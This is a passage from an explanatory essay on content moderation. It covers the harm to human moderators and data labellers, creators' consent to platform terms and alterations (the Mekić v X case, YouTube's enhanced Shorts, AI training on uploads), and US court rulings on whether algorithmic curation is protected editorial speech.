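In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several people connected with Sama to testify. The moderators say the director's sworn statement makes misleading claims, including that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its system had no surveillance features. The court had not yet set a hearing date, according to Capital Business's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). In November the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators'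 Mental Health* (2026).

The dispute over Meta's role matters morally as well as legally. A contractor can pay for counsellors, but it can't do much about the pace or the material if the client sets both. If the moderators prove that Meta set them, its contracts with Sama do little to reduce what it owes the moderators.

### Making the material easier to look at

Companies can try to protect reviewers by changing what appears on the screen. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which people who reviewed blurred or greyscale images felt better and were as accurate as before. Letting reviewers uncover parts of a blurred image also reduced distress. But *No evidence of protection* (2026) cites newer independent research in which blurring and greyscale did not reduce harm. It also describes an experiment with 202 people in which imagining a pane of bulletproof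 glass between oneself and the screen, a tip found on many websites, gave no protection. Showing reviewers cheerful pictures during breaks has had mixed results, and in one trial experienced moderators became more stressed.

Park and colleagues tested whether softening the words would help reviewers of hate speech. They split 80 people into four groups of 20 and asked each person to keep or delete 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments, and another saw them with the target of the abuse covered. A third saw versions in which a language model had replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. The last group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original wording.

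| Version of the comments | Mood, before and after (higher is better) | Fatigue, before and after | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.00, 1.95 | 2.60, 9.05 | 79% | 62% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.65, 2.70 | 2.25, 6.20 | 75% | 54% | 18 |
| Insults softened | 10.35, 0.20 | 2.80, 8.35 | 80% | 67% | 26 |
| Both, with the option to reveal | 10.35, −0.30 | 3.75, 10.50 | 79% | 71% | 25 |

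Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly on either measure afterwards. They also did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the share of hateful comments they deleted. But participants who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, and 75% of those asked said that the softer wording protected them. They may have felt protected without being protected, although 20 people per group is too few to detect a modest benefit, and one session can't show what happens over months. Only 11 participants had ever worked as moderators.

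Softening the insults also made the task about 40% longer, so a company that adopted the method without relaxing its quotas would replace one source of stress with another. The researchers started with comments in which people had already marked the offensive phrases. On a live platform, software would have to find those phrases first, and software that did this reliably could probably decide many of the clear cases alone.

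Rotating reviewers between disturbing and harmless queues lowers each person's exposure, which the survey results suggest is worth doing, but it also means that more people see the material. Rotation clearly reduces total injury only if heavy exposure does disproportionate damage, for example if the tenth killing a reviewer watches in a day does more harm than the first.

Counselling seems to help moderators less than one might hope. In research by Spence and colleagues summarised in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, moderators reported less distress if they talked to colleagues or had access to mental health services, but using those services was not linked to less distress. This doesn't prove that counselling fails, because the most distressed moderators may be the ones who use it. Some avoided it for fear of traumatising the counsellor. Time to talk to colleagues is cheap to provide, but a target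 of 50 seconds per post leaves little room for it.

### Replacing the reviewers

If these tools achieve little, the surest protection is not to show people the material. The earlier calculation of expected loss can account for injury to reviewers by counting it as part of r, the cost of a review. Suppose that for a graphic video m = 10, w = 4 and r = 0.1. A person then looks at every video whose probability of breaking the rules is between 0.01 and 0.975. If the injury raises r to 0.4, the range shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.9. Software then removes more videos on its own, including some with nearly a one-in-ten chance of following the rules.

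Creators would bear part of that burden, and some of their videos are important. A filmed execution may be propaganda or evidence of a war crime. The digital rights group EFF (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's warning that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. A person's knowledge of the context can be most useful for the videos that injure reviewers most, so something would be lost if software took over all of the worst material.

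In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and dismissed workers are contesting the cuts, according to Elton (2026) in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. TikTok says automated detection already accounts for more than 97% of its removals. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. She described a job full of pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

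TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, so the remaining share could be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. The company's percentage doesn't show that software could have found these too, or that the London moderators found them.

Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says people disapprove when companies make humans look at terrible things, and also complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it. Heer agrees that Meta can't win, but points out that it created the problem by building platforms too large to manage. The two complaints are also compatible. Ouazar can object both to what the work involved and to how it ended, just as miners have fought for both safer pits and their jobs.

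Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that TikTok and Meta have cut moderation teams in Ireland and Spain while relying more on AI and moving some of the work elsewhere. Moving work to a country with lower wages and weaker health cover can leave reviewers worse off, even if there are fewer of them.

Severance terms also vary. TikTok offered staff in Dublin a lump sum that included a month's pay for each year of service (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). In Barcelona, the contractor Telus dismissed 2,062 people after Meta ended its contract. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller union has asked a court to cancel the dismissals, which it calls retaliation against workers who exercised their rights (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*,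 2026). More than half of those workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. If PTSD can last for at least a year after someone leaves, a departing reviewer may need health cover more than a lump sum.

### The people who label the data

EFF calls sparing moderators the main benefit of automation, but notes that the people hired to train the models are in a similar position. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes comparable risks for people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour.

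Thirty former Sama workers in Nairobi sued Meta and Sama in 2026 over work of this kind. They say they labelled images, video and audio to train Meta's AI, including some material from the company's smart glasses. One worker, called MAE in the court papers, said that everything he saw on his first day was sexual and that later material showed children being abused. He says that when he protested, his employer gave him a confidentiality agreement to sign. The group is seeking 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. Sama dismissed MAE on April 30, 2026, two weeks after Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the company's planned job cuts. Because these are allegations about work on Meta's AI in general, they don't establish how much harmful material workers must see to build a moderation filter.

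Labelling probably exposes fewer people overall than moderation does, because a label can influence a model's decisions on millions of later videos, while a moderator's decision settles one case. This effect is strongest in hash matching of abuse images. But exposing fewer people doesn't help a labeller who spends whole shifts on such images. They need the same warning, treatment and limits on exposure as a moderator.

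Automation also doesn't cancel what companies owe moderators who have already been hurt. Former moderators' decisions helped train the systems that are replacing them. If those systems save the billions of dollars that insiders expect, Meta could afford long-term treatment for the moderators without waiting for a court to decide whether it employed them.

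## What have creators consented to?

Creators, like reviewers, agree to a company's terms before they know what will follow. They usually open an account with one click on a button marked "Sign up" or "Agree", and companies cite that click to justify almost everything they later do with a creator's work.

The usual standard for consent comes from medicine. A patient validly consents to an operation if the surgeon has explained what it involves and the patient has understood, could realistically have refused, and can still change their mind. Under EU privacy law, consent to the use of personal data must similarly be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Companies often rely on other legal grounds, such as a contract, so a practice can be lawful without meeting this standard.

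The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguished knowingly authorising something from merely satisfying an institution's rules for permission, for example by signing the right form. Clicking "Agree" satisfies the rules, but there is little evidence that the person clicking knowingly authorises what comes next.

### Terms that almost nobody reads

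Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, examined the terms of 13 platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They found complicated language, many vague phrases, and little information about how long companies keep data or whom they share it with. No company explicitly promised in its terms that users could accept some practices and refuse others, or withdraw their agreement later. A platform's settings can still offer such choices, but new users have to find them.

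Social media terms average more than 6,000 words, according to research cited in *Designing for Understanding* (2026). At 250 words a minute, they take about 24 minutes to read. A creator who posts on five platforms would need about two hours to read all five sets, and more time whenever a company revised its terms.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested how many people read terms of service. They invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and told them they were helping to evaluate it before its launch. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) describes how they repeated the experiment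 in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over.

| | Undergraduates | Adults aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 78% |
| Average time on the privacy policy, if opened | 73 seconds | About 70 seconds |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Accepted the privacy policy | 97% | 91% |
| Accepted the terms of service | 93% | 83% |
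| Price of membership under the terms | A first-born child | A kidney or other "redundant organ" |

The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken them around 16 minutes to read. An average reader gets through about 210 words in 51 seconds. Half of the students spent 14 seconds or less. Those who rejected the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, so reading may have changed some minds, though suspicious people may also read more.

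The participants had little at stake, because they believed they could delete the account afterwards, so people might read more carefully before joining a service that matters to them. However, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite research on real software sellers in which fewer than 0.2% of more than 48,000 visitors opened the terms.

Better design helps people understand privacy policies, but only up to a point. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, then quizzed them. Even with the most successful design, which ended with timed slides recapping the policy, only 41.7% of parents passed at the first attempt. In three of the designs, parents who scored below 80% had to review the policy and try again, and 66.4% of them improved.

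### Could a creator go elsewhere?

A creator who dislikes a platform's terms can usually move their videos to another platform, but not their followers. Someone who lives off an audience of half a million would have to start again. Moving may not bring better terms either, since Kang and McCosker found similar faults across platforms.

Large organisations also have limited room to refuse. Bengani (2018), in *Controlling the Conversation*, reported from a meeting of journalists and technology companies that news publishers had to accept the platforms' moderation standards before setting their own, because so much of their audience was on those platforms.

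David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Creators are better off than Hume's passenger because they chose to join, many of them post on several platforms, and losing followers is far less serious than drowning. A company that offers free hosting and a large audience also doesn't wrong anyone merely by attaching conditions.

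The objection is stronger when the company changes its terms later. A creator who has spent five years building an audience loses far more by refusing new terms than someone with no followers loses by refusing the original ones. A dominant company can therefore get creators to agree to terms that few newcomers would have accepted, and their continued use of the platform is weak evidence that they approve.

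A creator can normally withdraw a work by deleting the video or closing the account. This stops the platform from showing the work, but does not undo what the company has already done with it.

### Removal, reduced reach and unexpected attention

Agreeing to an X-ray isn't agreeing to surgery, and a creator who accepts one use of their work hasn't thereby accepted the others.

Removal is the easiest practice to defend. Almost everyone who joins TikTok or Facebook knows that the company deletes some posts, and creators benefit when it deletes spam and threats aimed at them. Neither company lets creators opt out, because the rules would protect nobody if harassers could decline them. Creators can plausibly be said to accept the published rules and some risk of mistakes. But the Brazilian user whose breast cancer post Instagram removed had not agreed to lose a post that followed the rules.

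Creators know much less about reduced distribution. YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators from across the United States judged the quality of videos, and their judgments helped train the recommendation software. More recently, YouTube announced that teenagers would see no results for search terms linked to age-restricted or rule-breaking material. Blocking a whole search term could also hide harmless videos that match it. Neither measure depends on the creator's agreement. TikTok at least notifies creators when it makes their whole account ineligible for its main feed, so they can decide whether to stay on those terms.

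Most creators would usually be glad to reach more people, but not always. A joke that a teenager meant for 200 friends can draw thousands of hostile strangers. In November 2025 YouTube began tagging some Shorts, its short vertical videos, with the places they show, so that people searching for a location would find them (YouTube's *Creator updates*). The museum guide with the rifle clip would probably welcome the visitors, but someone who films near home might not want strangers to know where that is. Creators can correct the tags or opt out, but only if they know about them.

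When a live stream on a phone ends, YouTube's software cuts a short highlight from it, and the creator decides whether to upload it. Asking first is little burden for the company in this case, and it means that the creator has agreed to that particular clip. On TikTok, creators can limit who may watch a video, but they then give up the chance of a larger audience.

### Mekić v X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher with about 20,000 followers on X, shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The article contained the term "child porn". X's software flagged the post and restricted his entire account. X stopped suggesting his name when people typed it, removed his posts from search results, and stopped showing them in the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

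X did not tell Mekić about the restriction. He found out because other users couldn't find his account. An undisclosed restriction is often called a shadowban. He wrote to X and received a standard reply. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that one of his posts had triggered the restriction but had broken no rule, and that X had lifted the restriction.

Mekić paid $9.68 a month for a premium account. He sued without a lawyer, using an EU procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X argued that he had still been able to use the service's main functions and that it had never promised him unlimited access. It also relied on its terms, which let it stop providing paid services "at any time and for any reason".

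On July 5, 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled that X had broken its contract with Mekić. The court held that X could not rely on the terms, which were unfair under EU consumer law because they let X change or suspend its side of the agreement whenever it liked. It awarded Mekić $1.87, about six days' subscription, and ordered X to give him an effective point of contact.

The court also found that X had not given Mekić the statement of reasons that EU law requires, but it refused to issue a formal declaration on this because he had since learned the reasons. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) describes the case mainly as one about the Digital Services Act, but the only formal declaration concerned the contract. The contract ruling matters more for the question of consent, because Mekić had accepted terms that seemed to permit almost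 anything and the court did not treat his acceptance as permission.

The ruling applied consumer protection rules, and a full-time creator who runs a channel as a business may not count as a consumer. The argument could therefore protect the people who depend most on a platform less than it protects casual users.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, notes that the restriction on Mekić was fairly easy to prove because anyone could search for his account. A creator whose videos appear less often in a feed can't run the same test, and fewer views may only mean that people have lost interest. Leerssen also mentions a Belgian case in which a court awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279 over undisclosed restrictions by Meta. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he had argued, among other things, that Meta broke its contract and used unfair terms,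 but the award rested on data protection law.

No one appealed the $1.87 ruling. X had complained at the hearing that the procedure didn't allow an appeal. The appeal came in a separate case, which Mekić had brought to see the data X held about him. On July 4, 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ordered X to explain the automated decision and hand over notes from Guano, X's internal record of moderation actions on an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

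X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a confidentiality agreement, and he refused. In March 2025 the court declined to lift the penalty because X could have complied but chose not to, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. X also appealed against the original order. By then Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

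On April 14, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with Mekić. The judges read the uncensored Guano notes and considered X's reasons for each redaction. X argued that disclosure would help people evade its systems, but it could not show a concrete risk for most of the notes. X may withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions, which could help people who run bots (ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026)). The Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that the ruling took effect immediately (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). She saw it as an application of existing law to one case, not as a new interpretation.

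It took Mekić two and a half years to get this far, over a restriction that X admitted was a mistake. Few creators would have his legal knowledge or patience.

### Staff who look at private items

Creators also upload work they aren't ready to publish or never intend to. YouTube has told them that its reviewers may look at videos marked private, for example to check for copyright problems and abuse. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them in transit, but when someone reports a chat, Meta receives up to five of the most recent messages from the reported person or group. Neither creators nor senders can opt out.

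Someone who marks a video "private" reasonably expects that nobody else will watch it, so a sentence in the terms or on a help page is poor evidence that they agreed to have it inspected. Protecting other people is a better justification for inspecting private videos. A private video can show a child being abused, and the abuser's refusal to allow inspection shouldn't count. This justifies looking for serious harm, but it hardly justifies checking whether a video suits advertisers, at least until the creator publishes it.

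It also depends on whether staff stay within its limits. X's Guano notes suggest one way to check this. If a company logs each time an employee opens a private item, the creator could later ask to see the log. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, the company could leave out the employee's name and the exact time but would still have to give the day.

### YouTube's altered Shorts

In the summer of 2025, some YouTube Shorts began to look different from the videos their creators had uploaded. Viewers had noticed unnaturally smooth faces and hair since June, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using "machine learning" to tweak creators' Shorts* (2025). Rick Beato, a musician with more than 5 million subscribers, thought a clip of his interview with Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready looked filtered. On August 15, his friend Rhett Shull posted a video showing changes to both musicians'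 Shorts (Windows Central's *It just looks wrong*).

Shull's complaint was mainly about trust. He expected viewers to think that he had used AI to make his videos or was cutting corners, and he objected that YouTube had changed his work "without my consent or knowledge". Mr. Bravo, an artist who runs his videos through an old video recorder to give them the grainy look of the 1980s, complained that YouTube's software had removed some of the grain, according to The Atlantic's *YouTube's Sneaky AI 'Experiment'* (2025).

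YouTube answered that it was running an experiment on some Shorts, using "traditional machine learning" rather than generative AI to remove blur and visual noise, much as a smartphone does with photographs. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that machine learning is a branch of AI. The Atlantic added that software for sharpening video can use the same process as software that generates it.

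The choice of label makes little difference to the creators' complaint. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it's been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025) pointed out that YouTube changed videos their creators had already approved, whereas a phone processes a picture before the photographer sees it. Viewers who dislike the result blame the creator, whose name is on the video.

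YouTube's conduct was probably legal, according to the University of Sydney's *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*. Creators also accept many alterations without complaint, such as the compression and resolution changes that every large video service makes so that uploads play on different devices. But compression is meant to preserve what the creator made within technical limits, whereas YouTube's sharpening changed how it looked to suit someone else's idea of quality.

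On August 26, 2025, YouTube said that it was working on an opt-out. It later announced AI software that raises the resolution of older or low-quality videos, and promised to keep the original files, label the enhanced versions and let creators refuse the enhancement (YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*). The advanced settings of YouTube Studio now have two boxes, one for visual and one for audio enhancement (YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements*).

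YouTube's opt-out is an improvement, but it falls short of the medical standard for consent. The boxes are available only on a computer, and unchecking them affects only future uploads. Opting out can also remove features that viewers like, such as volume leveling. Most importantly, YouTube enhances videos unless the creator objects, so a creator who has never opened the advanced settings has made no choice.

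YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material. In May 2026, it began labelling some undisclosed material automatically, though creators can correct most of these labels (YouTube (2026)).

Creators on X have also had to worry about what other users do with their pictures through Grok, the company's AI system. In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court (2026) barred X and Grok from producing or distributing images that undress people, if those people live in the Netherlands or the images are made or spread there. The ban protects the people in the photographs but does not give photographers a general right to stop others from editing their work.

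### Uploads as training material

Platforms also use uploads to train software, and creators can't easily see this or fully undo it. Deleting a video removes it from the site, and the company can leave it out of the next model, but models already trained on it don't change.

In December 2024 YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI models on their videos. It is off by default. The setting doesn't cover Google, which confirmed in 2025 that it trains its own models on YouTube videos. In May 2025 Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU and gave them a form to object. X changed its terms in November 2024 to allow training on users' posts, and has offered a setting to keep posts from being used for Grok.

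These arrangements require different degrees of agreement. YouTube's setting for outside companies requires a decision by the creator, while Meta and X leave it to people to object. The NameDrop results suggest that many people never learn there is something to object to.

The purpose of the training matters as well as the default. Training a filter on removed threats protects the people who use the service, including its creators. A model that makes videos may compete with the creators whose work it learned from, and they have a good claim to be asked or paid. Companies could once have asked for consent to each purpose separately, because a nudity filter could only detect nudity. Now that general-purpose language models do moderation, as Meta's Muse Spark is meant to, a creator who lets a company train its "safety systems" may also be helping to train a chatbot.

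### Is consent the right test?

Some people think accepting a platform's terms is enough to count as consent. An American appeals court took roughly this position when it held a man responsible for credit card fees listed on a web page. He had ticked a box saying he had read the page, but he hadn't (*Demystifying Legalese* (2024)). Nobody could run a platform for a billion people by negotiating with each of them, and adults can reasonably agree to something without studying the details, as they do when they buy a train ticket.

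The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a person who signs a standard form agrees specifically to the few points they discussed and to the general type of deal. They also give blanket assent to the remaining terms, provided these are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the deal itself. On this account, a creator is bound by an ordinary rule against spam that they never read, but not by an unreasonable clause, such as one claiming ownership of everything they publish elsewhere.

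Llewellyn's argument works well for removal under published rules and for routine compression. But clicking to accept the terms doesn't show which of them are unreasonable, so the argument relies on someone deciding that, as a judge had to in Mekić's case.

Others want specific consent to each use. This approach suits alteration, location tags and the training of generative models, because the platform can still work well if some creators refuse. YouTube's two boxes show that offering the choice is feasible. Asking creators beforehand would be better still, at least for changes that viewers will attribute to them.

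Specific consent doesn't work for enforcement because the people whose posts most need removing would refuse it. It also becomes meaningless if companies ask too often. If 74% of students skip a single policy, a creator who faces 30 separate requests will probably click through them too. Companies would do better to ask only about a few uses that creators care about and to treat silence as refusal.

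A third group thinks consent is the wrong test and that creators need fair rules, notice and a way to contest decisions. Oeldorf-Hirsch, who ran the NameDrop experiments, told UConn Today that the practice of notifying people and leaving the choice to them is broken. Bengani found that creators often didn't know why a platform had taken their work down. Vargas Penagos follows the European Court of Human Rights in treating procedural safeguards as part of the protection of free expression.

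This view is strongest for removal, reduced distribution and the inspection of private items, where a company sometimes has to act against a creator's wishes. Mekić needed X to tell him that it had restricted his account and to correct its mistake within days, not to ask his permission first.

Fair procedure is a poor substitute for consent when the company has no need to override the creator. Even an excellent appeals system would not have made it acceptable to remove the grain from Mr. Bravo's videos, because he had done nothing that called for a decision about them. A right to contest a decision also helps only creators who know that the company has acted, which is why undisclosed demotion is so hard to justify on any of these views.

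## Does curating make the platform an editor in law?

X defended its restriction on Danny Mekić by citing a contract. In the United States, companies that face laws or lawsuits over their feeds often argue instead that choosing what to show is speech, so the First Amendment protects it as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. The Supreme Court has accepted this comparison for removing and demoting posts. Judges disagree about whether it extends to recommendations, and about whether a company that claims an editor's rights should also face an editor's legal risks.

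### Choosing without reading

A newspaper editor and a social network both choose from a large supply of material and decide what goes on top, but someone at the newspaper reads each article before printing it. An editor can lose a libel case over a false accusation in a reader's letter that she printed, because she could have read the letter and rejected it.

Even newspapers don't check everything they print. In 1960, the *New York Times* ran a civil rights advertisement that contained factual errors, which its staff had not checked against the paper's own past articles. An Alabama jury awarded a city official $500,000 for libel, but the US Supreme Court overturned the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that a public official must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the newspaper's failure to check was at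 most negligent.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the law applied even to booksellers who didn't know what was in their books. Booksellers who risked punishment for any obscene book on their shelves would stock only what they had read, and the public would lose lawful books as well. A platform that was liable for every upload would have the same reason to publish only what it had checked.

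A platform that merely stores a video is much like a bookshop. A feed goes further, because its software picks the next video for a particular person. Suppose a bookseller gave a child a book he hadn't read because similar children had liked it, and the book taught the child a deadly game. He would deserve some blame if he had reason to think his stock included such books. A platform has that reason, because it can estimate how many of the posts it recommends are dangerous, even though it doesn't know which ones.

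Not having read a post is therefore a fair excuse for storing it but a weaker one for promoting it. People can't read every post, but they could read more of the ones that spread furthest. If reviewers at the imaginary platform described earlier read the 1% of posts that it expected to show most widely, they would read 10,000 posts a day. At one minute per post, that would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Medium's curators already read stories before boosting them.

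### Why American law separates editing from liability

American courts once held online services to much the same standards as newspapers and bookshops. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge treated CompuServe like a bookshop because it had not reviewed the newsletter that contained the disputed statements. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because it enforced content rules on its message boards, partly with software that screened for offensive words. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

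Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its best-known clause says that an online service may not be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the first clause as covering a publisher's traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw a post, and many other courts have followed that reading. There are exceptions, including for federal crimes and copyright, but a platform can generally make editorial decisions about users' posts without the liability a newspaper would have for what it prints.

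### Moody v. NetChoice

Section 230 protects platforms mainly from lawsuits over what users post, while the First Amendment limits what governments can require of them. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. The Texas law, for example, barred them from "censoring" a post because of the viewpoint it expressed. Trade associations whose members included Facebook and YouTube sued.

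In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), all nine US Supreme Court justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of the largest platforms and had not examined what else the laws might cover, such as direct messages.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. She relied on *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), which struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. She concluded that Facebook and YouTube also exercise editorial control when they remove, label or demote posts under their own written standards. They don't lose protection by letting most posts through, just as parade organisers can admit almost everyone and still exclude one group's message. She also held that a state may not override a company's choices simply to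 produce a better balance of views.

Kagan left an important question open in a footnote, where she wrote that the court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to the company's own content standards.

John Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full. Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the discussion of earlier cases but not the part that applied them to Facebook and YouTube. That part therefore had a bare majority of five, which depended on Barrett's vote.

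### Barrett's question about AI

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes Barrett's description of three ways a company might use software. In her first example, people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate or take a certain position on public health, and they write an algorithm to find and delete those posts. The First Amendment protects their choice even if no person is involved when the software deletes a post, because the software is carrying out a decision people have already made.

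In Barrett's second example, the algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. She thought the constitutional answer might be different for that kind of algorithm.

In Barrett's third example, a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content. Barrett asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a large language model determines what counts as hateful. She did not answer, but wrote that technology may weaken the connection between removing content and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

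Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with sending the cases back. He wrote that newspaper editors are real human beings who assign and correct articles, while platforms have no part in selecting what users submit and leave most of the curation to algorithms. He noted that even the people who build AI systems often can't explain the systems' decisions, and he asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. The law professor Eugene Volokh, together with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, has argued that the First Amendment generally protects what AI produces.

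Barrett's first and third examples are the ends of a scale. A company can give a language model a long policy with definitions and examples, and test its decisions against those of experienced reviewers, as Meta says it does. The model then mostly applies choices that people have made. If the company only tells the model to "remove hateful posts", the model makes most of the choices, and the company may learn only afterwards which posts its rule covers. Barrett's test depends on how much people decided in advance, so a company can satisfy it without having anyone review individual posts.

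Even a long policy leaves gaps, and the two Meta reviewers who disagreed about the Pakistani politician's speech were applying the same rules. If a model had decided, nobody at Meta would have made that particular choice. But a newspaper's owner also hires editors whose decisions he can't foresee, and the newspaper keeps its rights. The comparison is imperfect because those editors are people with rights of their own.

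### Are recommendations the platform's own speech?

The first major ruling to use *Moody* against a platform came eight weeks later. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people film themselves choking until they pass out. TikTok's software had put a video of the challenge in her For You feed. Her mother had sued, and a judge had dismissed the case under Section 230.

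In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, revived most of the case. Judge Patty Shwartz relied on the Supreme Court's recent explanation that a platform's curation can be its own expression, and reasoned that a recommendation is then the platform's own speech. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided, so it did not cover TikTok's recommendation. In a footnote, she wrote that the result might have differed if Nylah had found the video by searching, because TikTok would then have been more like a repository of other people's material.

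Judge Paul Matey agreed with part of the result but relied mainly on the text and history of Section 230. In his view, it protects a company that merely hosts a video, but not one that distributes a video it knows is harmful. His approach would treat a platform somewhat like a bookseller, who becomes responsible for a book once he knows what is in it.

The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit took a different view in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). The case concerned white supremacist content that Dylann Roof allegedly saw on Facebook before he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 (Walker 2026). The daughter of the pastor Clementa Pinckney, one of the victims, argued that Facebook's design had helped to radicalise Roof. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims. It reasoned that arranging posts to increase engagement is part of publishing, because newspaper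 editors also choose front-page stories partly to hold readers' attention. It also held that she had not plausibly shown that Facebook caused the murders.

The two courts disagree about how much to infer from *Moody*. Kagan held that assembling other people's messages can be expressive, but she did not interpret Section 230. Assembling messages expressively doesn't necessarily make them the assembler's own. The editor of a poetry anthology, for example, expresses something by choosing the poems but did not write them. On the other hand, Anderson's mother complained not only about the video's content but also that TikTok's software, rather than another user, had selected it for a ten-year-old.

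### California's feeds for children

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, raises the question Kagan left open. It bars companies from giving minors feeds based on data about the minors or their devices unless a parent consents. Companies must also let parents limit their child's time on such feeds, with a default limit of one hour a day. Until 2027 the ban applies only if the company actually knows the user is a minor. After that, companies will have to assess users' ages.

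Meta, TikTok and Google sued over the law. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block it while the case continues, finding that the companies had not shown that their personalised feeds were expressive (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

The companies argued that a feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". California replied that the companies never decide what "this" is, and Davila agreed. Meta's software, for instance, estimates how likely a person is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines the estimates into a ranking score. Nobody at the company forms a view about the post. Davila called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He wrote that when the companies show someone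 cat videos, it is not because their executives think cats are good.

Davila distinguished personalisation from moderation. When YouTube bans videos that promote voter suppression, people have judged that such videos are harmful and written a rule, and the First Amendment protects that judgment. He rejected the companies' argument that moderation and personalisation were too intertwined to separate, because the systems first exclude or demote what the company disfavours, a step SB 976 does not regulate, and then rank what is left.

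The companies also pointed out that people design, monitor and set goals for the ranking software. Davila replied that human involvement can't make an unexpressive message expressive, and that aiming to maximise engagement is not a message. This goes further than Barrett, who only asked whether software that guesses what users like might be treated differently.

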